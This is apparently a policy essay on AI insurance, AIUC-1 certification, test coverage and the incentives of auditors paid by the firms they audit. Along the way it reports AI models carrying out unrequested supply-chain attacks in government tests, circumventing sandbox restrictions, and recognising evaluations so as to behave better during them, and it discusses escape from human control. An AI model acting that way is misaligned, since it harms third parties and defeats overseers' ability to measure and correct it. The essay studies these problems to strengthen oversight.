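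Limebear also compares AIUC-1 with PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. PCI DSS spread because card companies made it a condition of handling their cards. Insurers have much less power to impose such a requirement, as with reports on data breaches.

Regulators could strengthen demand from customers. AIUC, which disclosed its commercial interest, asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage independent reviews of financial institutions' high-risk AI systems. It didn't ask the board to require AIUC-1 or any other particular certificate. If national regulators adopted the idea, banks' purchasing departments would probably ask agent vendors for more evidence in order to satisfy those regulators.

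Passing this demand on to the companies that build the underlying models is harder. AIUC-1 requires users of those models to check their suppliers, and the society requirements call for the developer's test results on dangerous capabilities. If 1,000 certified companies asked the same three developers for those results, the developers would have a good reason to provide them. But the July standard doesn't specify which tests the developers must run, so each could supply results from a different set and still satisfy all 1,000 customers.

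## Which risks the tests cover and which they miss

Under AIUC-1, outsiders regularly test whether an airline's AI agent makes things up, but the main evidence about biological weapons is the model developer's own test results. An insurer would probably make a similar choice, paying for outside tests of errors like made-up answers and relying on the developer's results for biological weapons.

### What an insurer gains from a test

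Suppose an insurer covers an airline's AI agent up to $5 million. A set of tests would lead to fixes that cut the yearly chance of a $2 million data leak from 5% to 3%, preventing an expected $40,000 of harm a year. If victims can trace three in four leaks to the airline and file claims, the insurer saves an expected $30,000 a year, so it would be willing to pay $10,000 for the tests.

Another set of tests would halve the yearly chance that the agent helps someone carry out a biological attack, from 0.01% to 0.005%. If an attack would do $100 billion of harm, these tests would prevent an expected $5 million of harm a year, 125 times as much as the others. But the insurer never pays more than $5 million. If investigators could trace only one attack in ten to the agent, the tests would save the insurer an expected $25 a year.

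These numbers are invented, but they show how an insurer's interest in a risk can shrink as the danger grows. Insurers are likely to include a risk in their required tests if it leads to claims, someone can trace the harm to the policyholder, the loss falls within the policy limit, and testers can check for it cheaply and repeatedly.

Tracing harm can be hard even in an ordinary commercial dispute. Wolf River Electric, the solar company suing Google over false AI summaries, claims the summaries cost it $24 million in sales in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. It will probably have to connect those lost sales to what Google's software wrote, which is much harder than tracing harm to a false promise when a passenger has the transcript.

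| Risk | Leads to claims? | Traceable to the policyholder? | Within the policy limit? | Cheap to test repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak through prompt injection | Yes | Usually, from the agent's logs | Usually | Yes |
| False promise to a customer | Yes, though many customers never complain | Yes, from the transcript | Yes | Yes |
| Help with a biological weapon | Very rarely | Often not | No | In part; questions are cheap, but laboratory trials are expensive |
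| Developer's internal model acting beyond its authority | Only if it harms outsiders | Usually, if the developer kept logs | Sometimes | Rarely; testers need access to the developer's systems |

If the four conditions are right, payers will want tests for leaks and false promises, show little interest in tests for biological weapons, and mostly ignore developers' internal models until one causes an expensive accident.

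### What the standard and the policies contain

The full text of AIUC-1, which accompanied AIUC's response on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, mostly fits this prediction. The quarterly outside tests cover prompt injection and attempts to reach restricted information. But information can also leak without an attacker. For example, if the airline mixed up two customers' records, the agent might show one customer the other's booking. The standard calls for safeguards against this but doesn't specifically require an outside test of them.

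The tests for made-up answers should catch many false promises. One of the standard's suggested safeguards is to include citations for factual claims, but Air Canada's chatbot might have satisfied it, since it linked to the page with the correct policy while giving Jake Moffatt the wrong answer. A tester who compared the answer with the linked page would have caught the mistake.

AIUC-1's safety and society requirements include preventing AI agents from helping with biological weapons, and some of the requirements in this group can be met with documents alone. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* therefore advises buyers to ask what testing lies behind the documents.

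AIUC-1 has no requirement aimed at a developer's internal models. A developer could volunteer them for certification, and Schellman says assessments typically start with a company's riskiest agents, such as those that make the most decisions on their own. But the company chooses what to certify. The standard does cover a related risk at the airline, because testers check whether the agent takes unauthorized actions.

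Insurance policies follow a similar pattern. Armilla's latest policy covers data leaks and other people's financial losses from made-up or inaccurate answers, according to an announcement in FF News. The company offers limits of up to $25 million per organisation and says it has improved cover for autonomous agents (Armilla AI, 2026). The maximum would pay for a serious leak, but for only 0.025% of the losses from a $100 billion attack.

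A policy's definition of AI could affect coverage if a model exceeds its authority. Bloomberg Law describes one policy form that defines AI as a system using "human-defined objectives" to make predictions or decisions. An insurer could argue that an agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it falls outside that definition. A court might well reject the argument, but the policyholder would first have to contest it.

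The match between the four conditions and AIUC-1 is only modest evidence that insurers' incentives shaped the standard. The quarterly tests also cover angry and offensive answers, which embarrass a company but probably lead to few large claims. Testing for them looks more like a response to customers' worries than to insurers'.

### What developers and governments test

Frontier developers test for several of the dangers that payers leave out, and publish many of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated that model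 as a "High" hacking risk as a precaution.

Government institutes test for such dangers too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software or services that other people rely on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol carried out such unrequested attacks in 6.3% of runs.

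An underwriter couldn't use the 29.2% figure to set a premium, because the targets were simulated and the filters were off. But the result shows that testers can compare models on whether they exceed their authority, at least when a developer cooperates. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it can run tests even when it doesn't expect an insurance claim.

Developers' tests also have gaps. Their safety frameworks mostly name a few dangers in advance, such as hacking and biological weapons, and rarely commit the company to looking for unlisted ones.

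Insurers may still be interested in some dangerous AI behavior because it can also cause smaller losses. Bloomberg Law argues that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes civilizational harm, but that most AI events could be severe without being catastrophic. Its examples include an agent making unauthorised transactions and an AI-enabled cyberattack spreading through a shared supplier.

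Anthropic disclosed in the registration documents for its share offering that models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". A sandbox is an environment meant to stop a model from affecting anything outside it. If a model got out and damaged one company's systems, the loss might be $10 million, which a policy could cover. The same behaviour on a larger scale might cost billions. After a few of the smaller claims, insurers might start asking developers how they test their internal models, though this is conjecture. Claims seem much less likely to prompt insurers to ask about tests for biological weapons risks, because a failed attempt to build such a weapon would seldom lead to a claim.

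### Building to the test

Even when tests cover the right risk, companies can learn to pass them without becoming safer in other respects, and the best evidence of this comes from cars.

In 2012 IIHS, the American insurers' crash-testing institute, introduced a test in which 25% of a car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Real cars crash this way when a front corner hits a tree or another vehicle. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which earned a good rating afterward.

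Engineers at the institute later checked whether passengers had the same protection. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes how they crashed seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings, on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The poor one was the 2015 Toyota RAV4. The crash pushed its structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver-side crash had, and its door came open.

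Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, identified this deeper intrusion as the main reason for the lower passenger ratings. Looking at the cars would not have revealed the whole problem, because only two of the seven looked different on the two sides, and two others also had substantially more intrusion on the passenger's side. IIHS thought the manufacturers of those two had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

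The study covered only seven vehicles, all of one type, and for two of them the difference between the driver and passenger sides could have been normal variation. It also compared passengers with drivers, so it doesn't show that passengers were worse off than before the test existed. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

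IIHS also ran an older test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs. Both did well, including the RAV4. IIHS pointed out that testers in countries that drive on the left run this older test on the opposite side of many models, whereas no other organisation ran the newer one. Two vehicles can't prove much, but the result suggests that a second tester with slightly different methods makes it harder for carmakers to design cars just to pass the first tester's tests.

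The institute responded by adding a passenger-side test. From the 2018 model year, a vehicle needed a good or acceptable result on it to earn the institute's highest award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the first midsize cars tested had a poor or marginal structure. The study covered SUVs, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much manufacturers had improved.

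An airline could tune its agent to a test in the same way. Suppose the agent faces the same 400 refund questions every quarter, and the airline corrects every wrong answer it sees. The agent might score 99% on those questions but only 91% on new ones of the same kind. Based on the certificate, an insurer would expect the agent to mislead about one passenger in 100, but it would mislead about nine.

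A test can also stop distinguishing between products because they all pass. By 2016, more than four years had gone by since any vehicle earned less than a good rating in IIHS's older test, so underwriters could no longer use it to decide which cars were safer. A set of AI safety tests may likewise still work as a minimum standard after it stops helping insurers set prices.

### How an AI benchmark wore out

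AI tests can stop being useful much faster. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, contains 500 real programming problems. A model writes a fix for each, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

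In its audit, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they may have remembered the answers. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

About 82 of the 500 problems have faulty tests, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%, while a model that remembered the answers the faulty tests accept could score higher. An underwriter couldn't correct a score without knowing how much memorization had raised it and faulty tests had lowered it.

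The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that models tended to fail. OpenAI also competes on such benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. The audit is still a useful warning to insurers. A widely used test lasted about 18 months before a leading developer disowned it, and an insurer that had based its prices on the scores might not have known the test was flawed.

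AIUC-1 doesn't set a fixed list of test questions, so a company can't simply memorise the test. But the one benchmark it names as an example for testing harmful answers, ToxiGen, is a public collection of statements about minority groups, so developers can also train on it.

### When a model recognises the test

Some products can detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted, as American regulators revealed in 2015. An AI model might also recognise a safety test and behave better during it, even if nobody programmed it to.

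In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human comparison group's figure was 92%. Newer models may well do better.

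Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reports growing evidence that AI systems can "strategically adjust behavior when they detect being evaluated". METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored. That is strong evidence that they were paying attention to the test, but it doesn't show that they would have behaved better outside one.

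Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 5% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises four tests in five, its measured failure rate will be 1%. An insurer that relied on that figure would charge a fifth of what it should.

A model's ability to recognize tests matters less for refund questions. An agent that has misunderstood the fare rules will usually make the same mistake in a test, because the mistake isn't deliberate. A model that deliberately exceeds its authority has more reason to hide it during a test. So test recognition probably weakens tests most for some of the risks that payers already neglect.

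Researchers can look in a model's written chain of thought for signs that it recognized a test. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board against relying on this reasoning, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. It recommended records of what the agent did, such as which tools it used and who approved its actions. These records are better evidence of the agent's conduct, but they can't show whether it behaved well only because it had spotted the test. Testers would probably need to read the reasoning as well, with caution, to judge that.

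### Keeping a battery useful

A battery's maintainers can slow this decline by hiding the questions, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official prompts, and regularly replacing some of them. But outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests are public. As a compromise, maintainers could publish questions after retiring them, so that outsiders could at least check how good the battery had been.

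Replacing questions makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose a battery has 500 questions and its maintainer replaces 100 every quarter. After a year, when the airline renews its insurance, only 100 of the original questions remain. If the agent gets about 95% of those right, the margin of error is about four percentage points (1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100)). The insurer couldn't confidently tell whether the agent had slipped from 97% to 94%. If the maintainer replaced only 50 questions a quarter, 300 would remain and the margin would fall to about 2.5 points, but companies would have longer to tune their agents to each question.

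But an insurer mostly needs to compare its customers with one another. It can do that with completely new questions, as long as every agent answers them at about the same time. That would be practical with software, because a tester can send the same questions to hundreds of agents in a day. Insurers could therefore accept having the questions replaced fairly often.

A new version of a test can also reveal which companies tuned their agents to the old one. Suppose two agents both score 97% on the old questions, but on the new ones the first scores 95% and the second 86%. Harder questions might explain why both scores fell, but not why the second fell so much further. The new questions may happen to cover the second agent's weak points, or its maker may have tuned it to the old questions. Either way, an underwriter would have a reason to look more closely before insuring both at the same price.

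Real accidents are a good source of new test questions. After Moffatt's case, a tester could ask every airline's agent whether passengers can claim a bereavement fare after travelling. AIUC wants financial institutions to classify incidents and near misses in a common way, recording what failed, what it led to, how long it took to detect, and which safeguard limited the loss. Near misses would be especially useful because they can reveal a weakness before it leads to a claim.

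Incident reports also show which harms a set of test questions cannot measure. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used reports from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways AI causes harm. They include attacks on AI systems and failures by the AI itself, both of which testers can try to reproduce. Another is deliberate harm by the people who design a system. For example, an agent built to mislead customers could pass every test of whether it follows its instructions.

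Insurers and certifiers that build their tests from a database of past incidents will keep getting better at preventing familiar accidents, but they will still learn little from it about disasters that haven't happened. Preventing familiar accidents is worthwhile even if it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If an airline's AI agent answers a million questions a year, cutting its rate of false promises from 0.6% to 0.06% means 5,400 fewer false promises to passengers each year.

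### Whether everyday tests help with catastrophic risks

Certificates for everyday risks could still make a catastrophe more likely if they drew effort away from preventing one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in testing frontier models employ only a few hundred people. Some might leave to test AI customer-service agents if that work paid more. A buyer could also mistake a certificate for proof that the underlying model is safe in every respect, and stop asking its developer about other risks.

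But some of the work serves both purposes. A tester who tries to make an airline's agent exceed its payment limit is asking much the same question as the institute that watched GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside its exercise. AIUC-1 also lists tamper-evident logs and sealed environments for running an agent's code, though both are optional. If thousands of companies bought these tools, the tools would probably become cheaper and better, which would also help auditors of frontier developers.

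Much less of this work would help test for biological weapons risks. Someone who checks refund answers against fare rules can't tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. That takes biologists, secure handling of dangerous information and sometimes experiments. Experience with jailbreaking would help testers check whether a model's filters can be bypassed, but not what the model could do without them.

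Both the harm and the benefit are conjecture. The net effect depends partly on where testers come from and where they go next. If certification drew 30 specialists away from frontier testing but trained 100 newcomers, frontier testing would gain staff only if more than 30 of those newcomers later moved into it. Counting these moves would be easier than measuring whether buyers had become complacent.

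AIUC could reduce the risk of diverting effort by changing what it accepts under its two society requirements. It could ask for results from named tests of dangerous capabilities, run by an outside institute, instead of any results the developer chooses to supply. The airline wouldn't have to run these tests itself, but its certificate would depend on whether the developer had let the institute test the model.

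## Whether an auditor paid by the audited can be trusted

An outside test of an AI system is only as reliable as the people who report the result, and the company being tested usually pays them. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the company also chooses the auditor, agrees with it on what to examine, and decides whether to hire it again the next year.

Suppose an auditing firm has 40 clients that each pay $50,000 a year, and it finds that an airline's AI agent makes too many false promises. If the firm fails the agent, the airline may take its $50,000 elsewhere. If the firm passes the agent and someone later exposes this, it might lose half its clients, or $1 million a year. Failing the agent is the better financial choice only if the chance of exposure is above 5% ($50,000 ÷ $1 million).

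Most auditors would never calculate whether leniency is profitable. But audit firms that are a little more forgiving keep a few more clients, so the market can become more lenient without anyone deciding to lie.

### How a client can get the report it wants

An airline that shops around for a lenient auditor can get a favourable report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor independently has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in the airline's AI agent. If the airline hired five in turn, it would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one favourable report, and it could show customers only that one.

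A strict auditor can still produce a misleading report if the airline narrows the scope of the audit. The airline might ask for tests in English only, even though a third of its passengers write to the agent in French. Everything in the report would be true, but many readers would assume it covered the whole agent.

An auditor may also have to judge its own work. If a firm writes the airline's plan for handling wrong answers and then audits that plan, giving it a bad mark would mean admitting that the firm had sold a bad plan.

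Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual warning about auditors paid by the audited. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite two studies of this conflict of interest in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. One looked at a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors in slices. The agency's business-oriented ratings team was less accurate than its internal surveillance team, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. These are correlations, so they can't show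 how much of the crisis came from who paid for the ratings.

### When factories could not choose their auditors

Duflo and colleagues' own study is stronger evidence because it was an experiment. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire private auditors, who measure the factories' pollution and report it to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be reapproved every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its approval.

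Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. Measuring pollution properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for 233 plants, chosen at random from 473 around Ahmedabad and Surat. The other 240 kept the old system. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

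| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at an average of 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees an audit, depending on accuracy |

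Near the end of the second year, engineers repeated measurements at a sample of plants under both arrangements. Under the old arrangement, auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

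Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, audited plants that had hired them and plants that hadn't at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant hadn't hired them. So the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

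About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its utilities cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over.

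The size of the reduction is uncertain. A few plants under the old arrangement had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were real, such as those plants' records of earlier violations.

They also can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But they argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and do no more work. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

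### What a second auditor could check in AI

The same conflict of interest can easily arise in AI auditing. Duflo and colleagues say that the audited party hires the auditor directly in every audit market they know of. The Gujarat remedy is harder to apply to AI because it relied on engineers repeating an auditor's measurement at the same place with the same method.

A second tester can come fairly close to repeating an auditor's test of refund questions. Suppose an auditor reports that an airline's agent failed two questions out of 400, and a second tester then asks it 400 new questions of the same kind. If the agent fails 20, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If it fails five, the difference could easily be luck, so the second tester would need a larger sample before accusing anyone.

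The second tester would also need the same version of the agent. In Gujarat, the typical repeat visit under the new arrangement came ten days after the audit. An airline's agent could change in that time, so the airline would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested.

Many of the most important questions about AI can't be settled by repeating a measurement, because there is no agreed quantity to measure. Two honest auditors could read the same records and disagree about whether a developer protects its models well enough, or whether a model might escape human control. A regulator couldn't fairly cut one auditor's pay just because the other disagreed. Paying auditors to agree might also teach them to guess each other's answers instead of reporting what they found.

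A second auditor could still confirm that the interviews took place, that the logs match the first auditor's report, and that the tests gave the reported results. These checks would catch invented evidence, which seems to have been common in Gujarat, but not a conclusion that was slightly too generous.

The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could shut a factory down. Making auditors more honest would make reports on AI developers more accurate, but it would reduce the danger only if someone acted on bad findings.

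### New York's audits of hiring software

A New York City law has already created a market for AI audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has applied to employers that rely heavily on automated tools in deciding whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and sex bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8 (40% ÷ 50%). Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem. Local Law 144 requires companies to publish the ratio but doesn't require them to reach any particular value.

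Few employers seem to have published the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because some may not use such tools and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software counts. A company could also commission an audit, dislike the results, and use that freedom to avoid publishing them by deciding that the law didn't apply.

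In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find, which came from 11 auditors. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights. More than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors weren't simply giving everyone good numbers.

However, the numbers were often hard to interpret. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some auditors produced the scores with a random number generator. The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit that included no data from its own applicants.

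A bigger problem was that 83% of the audits lacked some applicants' race or sex. Suppose another 100 people applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the ratio for women would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.4. These are extreme cases, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants had all belonged to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

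One auditor said whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may still have failed some tools, since companies might not publish those audits. Employers that published audits in both 2023 and 2024 almost always kept the same auditor, which could reflect good work, leniency or convenience.

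In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The city agency in charge had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Some concerned auditors' independence, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits.

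The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Companies can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the fines are a weak threat if complaints don't reach the right agency and officials miss most of the faults.

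The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. As Timko and Schmidt report, it accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints. It also refused to commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

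New York's experience is better evidence about weak supervision than about whether it matters who pays the auditor. The law allowed some of the audits' worst features, such as combined data, and an auditor paid by the city could have used them too. But Illinois will also let developers choose and pay their own auditors when its audit requirement begins in 2028, so its officials could face similar problems.

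### Whether AIUC loses money on a bad certificate

AIUC has more roles than any of New York's auditors. It writes AIUC-1, tests the agents, approves the outside auditors, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance that certified companies can buy. Zack Korman, a critic of the certificate, argues that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step, according to Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser adds that the company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor, and that audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC may also judge its own advice, since it helps companies fix gaps before it tests them.

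AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to audit strictly, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. An accounting firm that only collects a fee can't make that argument. The strength of the argument depends on who pays the claims, how large they can be and how soon they arrive.

The insurer Beazley issues the policies, so it is the first to pay claims. Firms that arrange policies for an insurer usually earn a commission, and sometimes share in the profits or losses. If AIUC has no such share, a bad certificate would cost it money mainly by damaging its reputation or its relationship with Beazley. AIUC would have good reason to fear losing Beazley, but that loss would be a slower and less certain penalty than paying the claims itself.

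Suppose a company would pay AIUC $50,000 to certify a weak agent, and that the agent, once insured, has a 2% chance each year of causing a claim for the full policy limit. With a $1 million limit, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, so AIUC would come out $30,000 ahead even if it paid every claim itself. With a $5 million limit, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, so AIUC would lose money by issuing the certificate if it had to pay more than half of each claim. This calculation leaves out AIUC's costs and any income from the premium.

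Claims can also take years to arrive. Jake Moffatt applied for his refund in November 2022 and won his case in 2024, even though his was a small claim over a short conversation. Wolf River Electric's lawsuit over Google's AI summaries concerns sales the company says it lost in 2024. Suppose AIUC issued 100 certificates in the first year and doubled the number each year. By the end of the third year it would have issued 700, and if claims took two years to arrive, it would only be starting to learn whether the first 100 were any good. AIUC's venture-capital investors would probably notice the start-up's rapid growth well before they noticed bad certificates.

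The reply also applies only to insured losses. If a company takes the certificate without the insurance, or if an agent causes harm that the policy excludes, AIUC faces no claim. Its insurance business therefore gives it little reason to be strict about the requirements on biological weapons.

Beazley may be the best check on AIUC. It has its own money at risk and could ask for the full test results, repeat some of the tests, or refuse to insure agents that barely passed. AIUC could make its reply much more convincing by publishing the share of losses it bears and the number of claims against certified agents.

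### Who counts as independent

Some auditors want stricter rules for their own profession. The White House accord asks AI companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires, so two developers could both comply with assessments of very different quality. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the accord sets no detailed standards for what the auditors must test.

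Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside review of auditors' work. These are sensible requests, though Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules that kept out less qualified competitors. She also says that if an evaluator helped design the controls it reviews, its objectivity deserves scrutiny. In the same article she praises a new service that combines SOC 2 reports with AIUC-1, although AIUC also helps fix gaps, which raises the same concern.

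*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another technology auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. An auditor has an obvious interest in saying so, but evidence from Gujarat supports the point. Plants there paid less for an audit than it cost to do one properly, so an honest auditor would have struggled to compete.

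The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* takes the opposite view and counts the freedom to choose an unlicensed auditor as an advantage. It argues that this avoids the usual problems of government licensing and that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their public promises. Licensing could shut out small groups such as METR, which know a lot about frontier models but aren't accounting firms. But the commission would find it hard to show that a company had broken a promise to hire someone "independent" when nobody has defined the word.

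Evaluators can also have political loyalties. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted many of the groups best suited to the work because of their ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and its supporters generally favour slowing AI development. An evaluator who holds that view might be very hard for a developer to influence with money and still not be neutral. A government that chose the auditors could also be biased, and might pick people who would be lenient with companies it favoured.

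### Remedies

No single remedy deals with lenient auditors, narrow scopes and auditors who judge their own work.

| Remedy | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Narrowing the scope | Auditing one's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer hires the auditor | Harder, but the client can change insurers | Helps for insured risks only | Helps if the insurer forbids it |
| Random assignment | Stops it | No help unless someone else sets the scope | Makes it less likely |
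| Accreditation | Little help | Helps if the rules set a minimum scope | Helps if the rules forbid it |
| A public supervisor | Makes leniency riskier | Helps if it sets a minimum scope | Can punish it |
| Disclosure | Exposes it if companies must report every audit | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Liability for auditors | Makes leniency riskier | May make it worse | Little help |

The insurer seems a natural choice to hire the auditor, since it pays if the auditor misses something. But an insurer that collects a $60,000 premium can't spend $50,000 on an audit and still pay claims, so for small customers it would have to rely on cheap automated tests. A frontier developer's premium could easily cover an audit. Even then, the insurer would mostly want to know about losses it had agreed to cover, and it might not want a written report that victims could use in court.

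AIUC already approves the outside auditors, so it could fairly easily assign one to each company at random and pay them all from a common fund. The companies would then have no say over who reviewed their evidence, although AIUC would still run its own tests.

Random assignment is harder with frontier developers, because few evaluators are qualified and each needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. A single three-year term that the developer could neither end early nor renew would give an evaluator time to learn without giving it a reason to please the developer.

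Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on accreditation. The state approved its auditors, checked their qualifications and limited how long they could stay with one client, but the auditors still reported false readings on a large scale. Accreditation can keep out people who don't know how to test an AI system, but it doesn't remove a competent auditor's incentive to be lenient.

A public supervisor could make auditors more trustworthy by checking their work, even when the companies they audit pay them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. The companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the Act didn't include that requirement.

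For frontier AI, a supervisor might need to repeat very few audits. If the six companies that signed the accord each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits, as in Gujarat, would mean about one repeat a year. In the earlier example, auditors did better by being honest once the chance of exposure exceeded 5%, so a 20% chance would be more than enough if the second audit reliably caught leniency. New York's experience shows that the supervisor would also need enough skilled staff and would have to be willing to look for problems before anyone complained.

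Disclosure is a cheaper safeguard against bias in audits that companies pay for. Gerchick and colleagues found that some New York audits had disappeared because newer versions had replaced them at the same web address. They recommend a public register that keeps old audits and records the version of each tool. A register for AI safety audits could also require companies to list each audit before it begins. If an airline then hired five auditors and published only one report, its customers would be able to see that.

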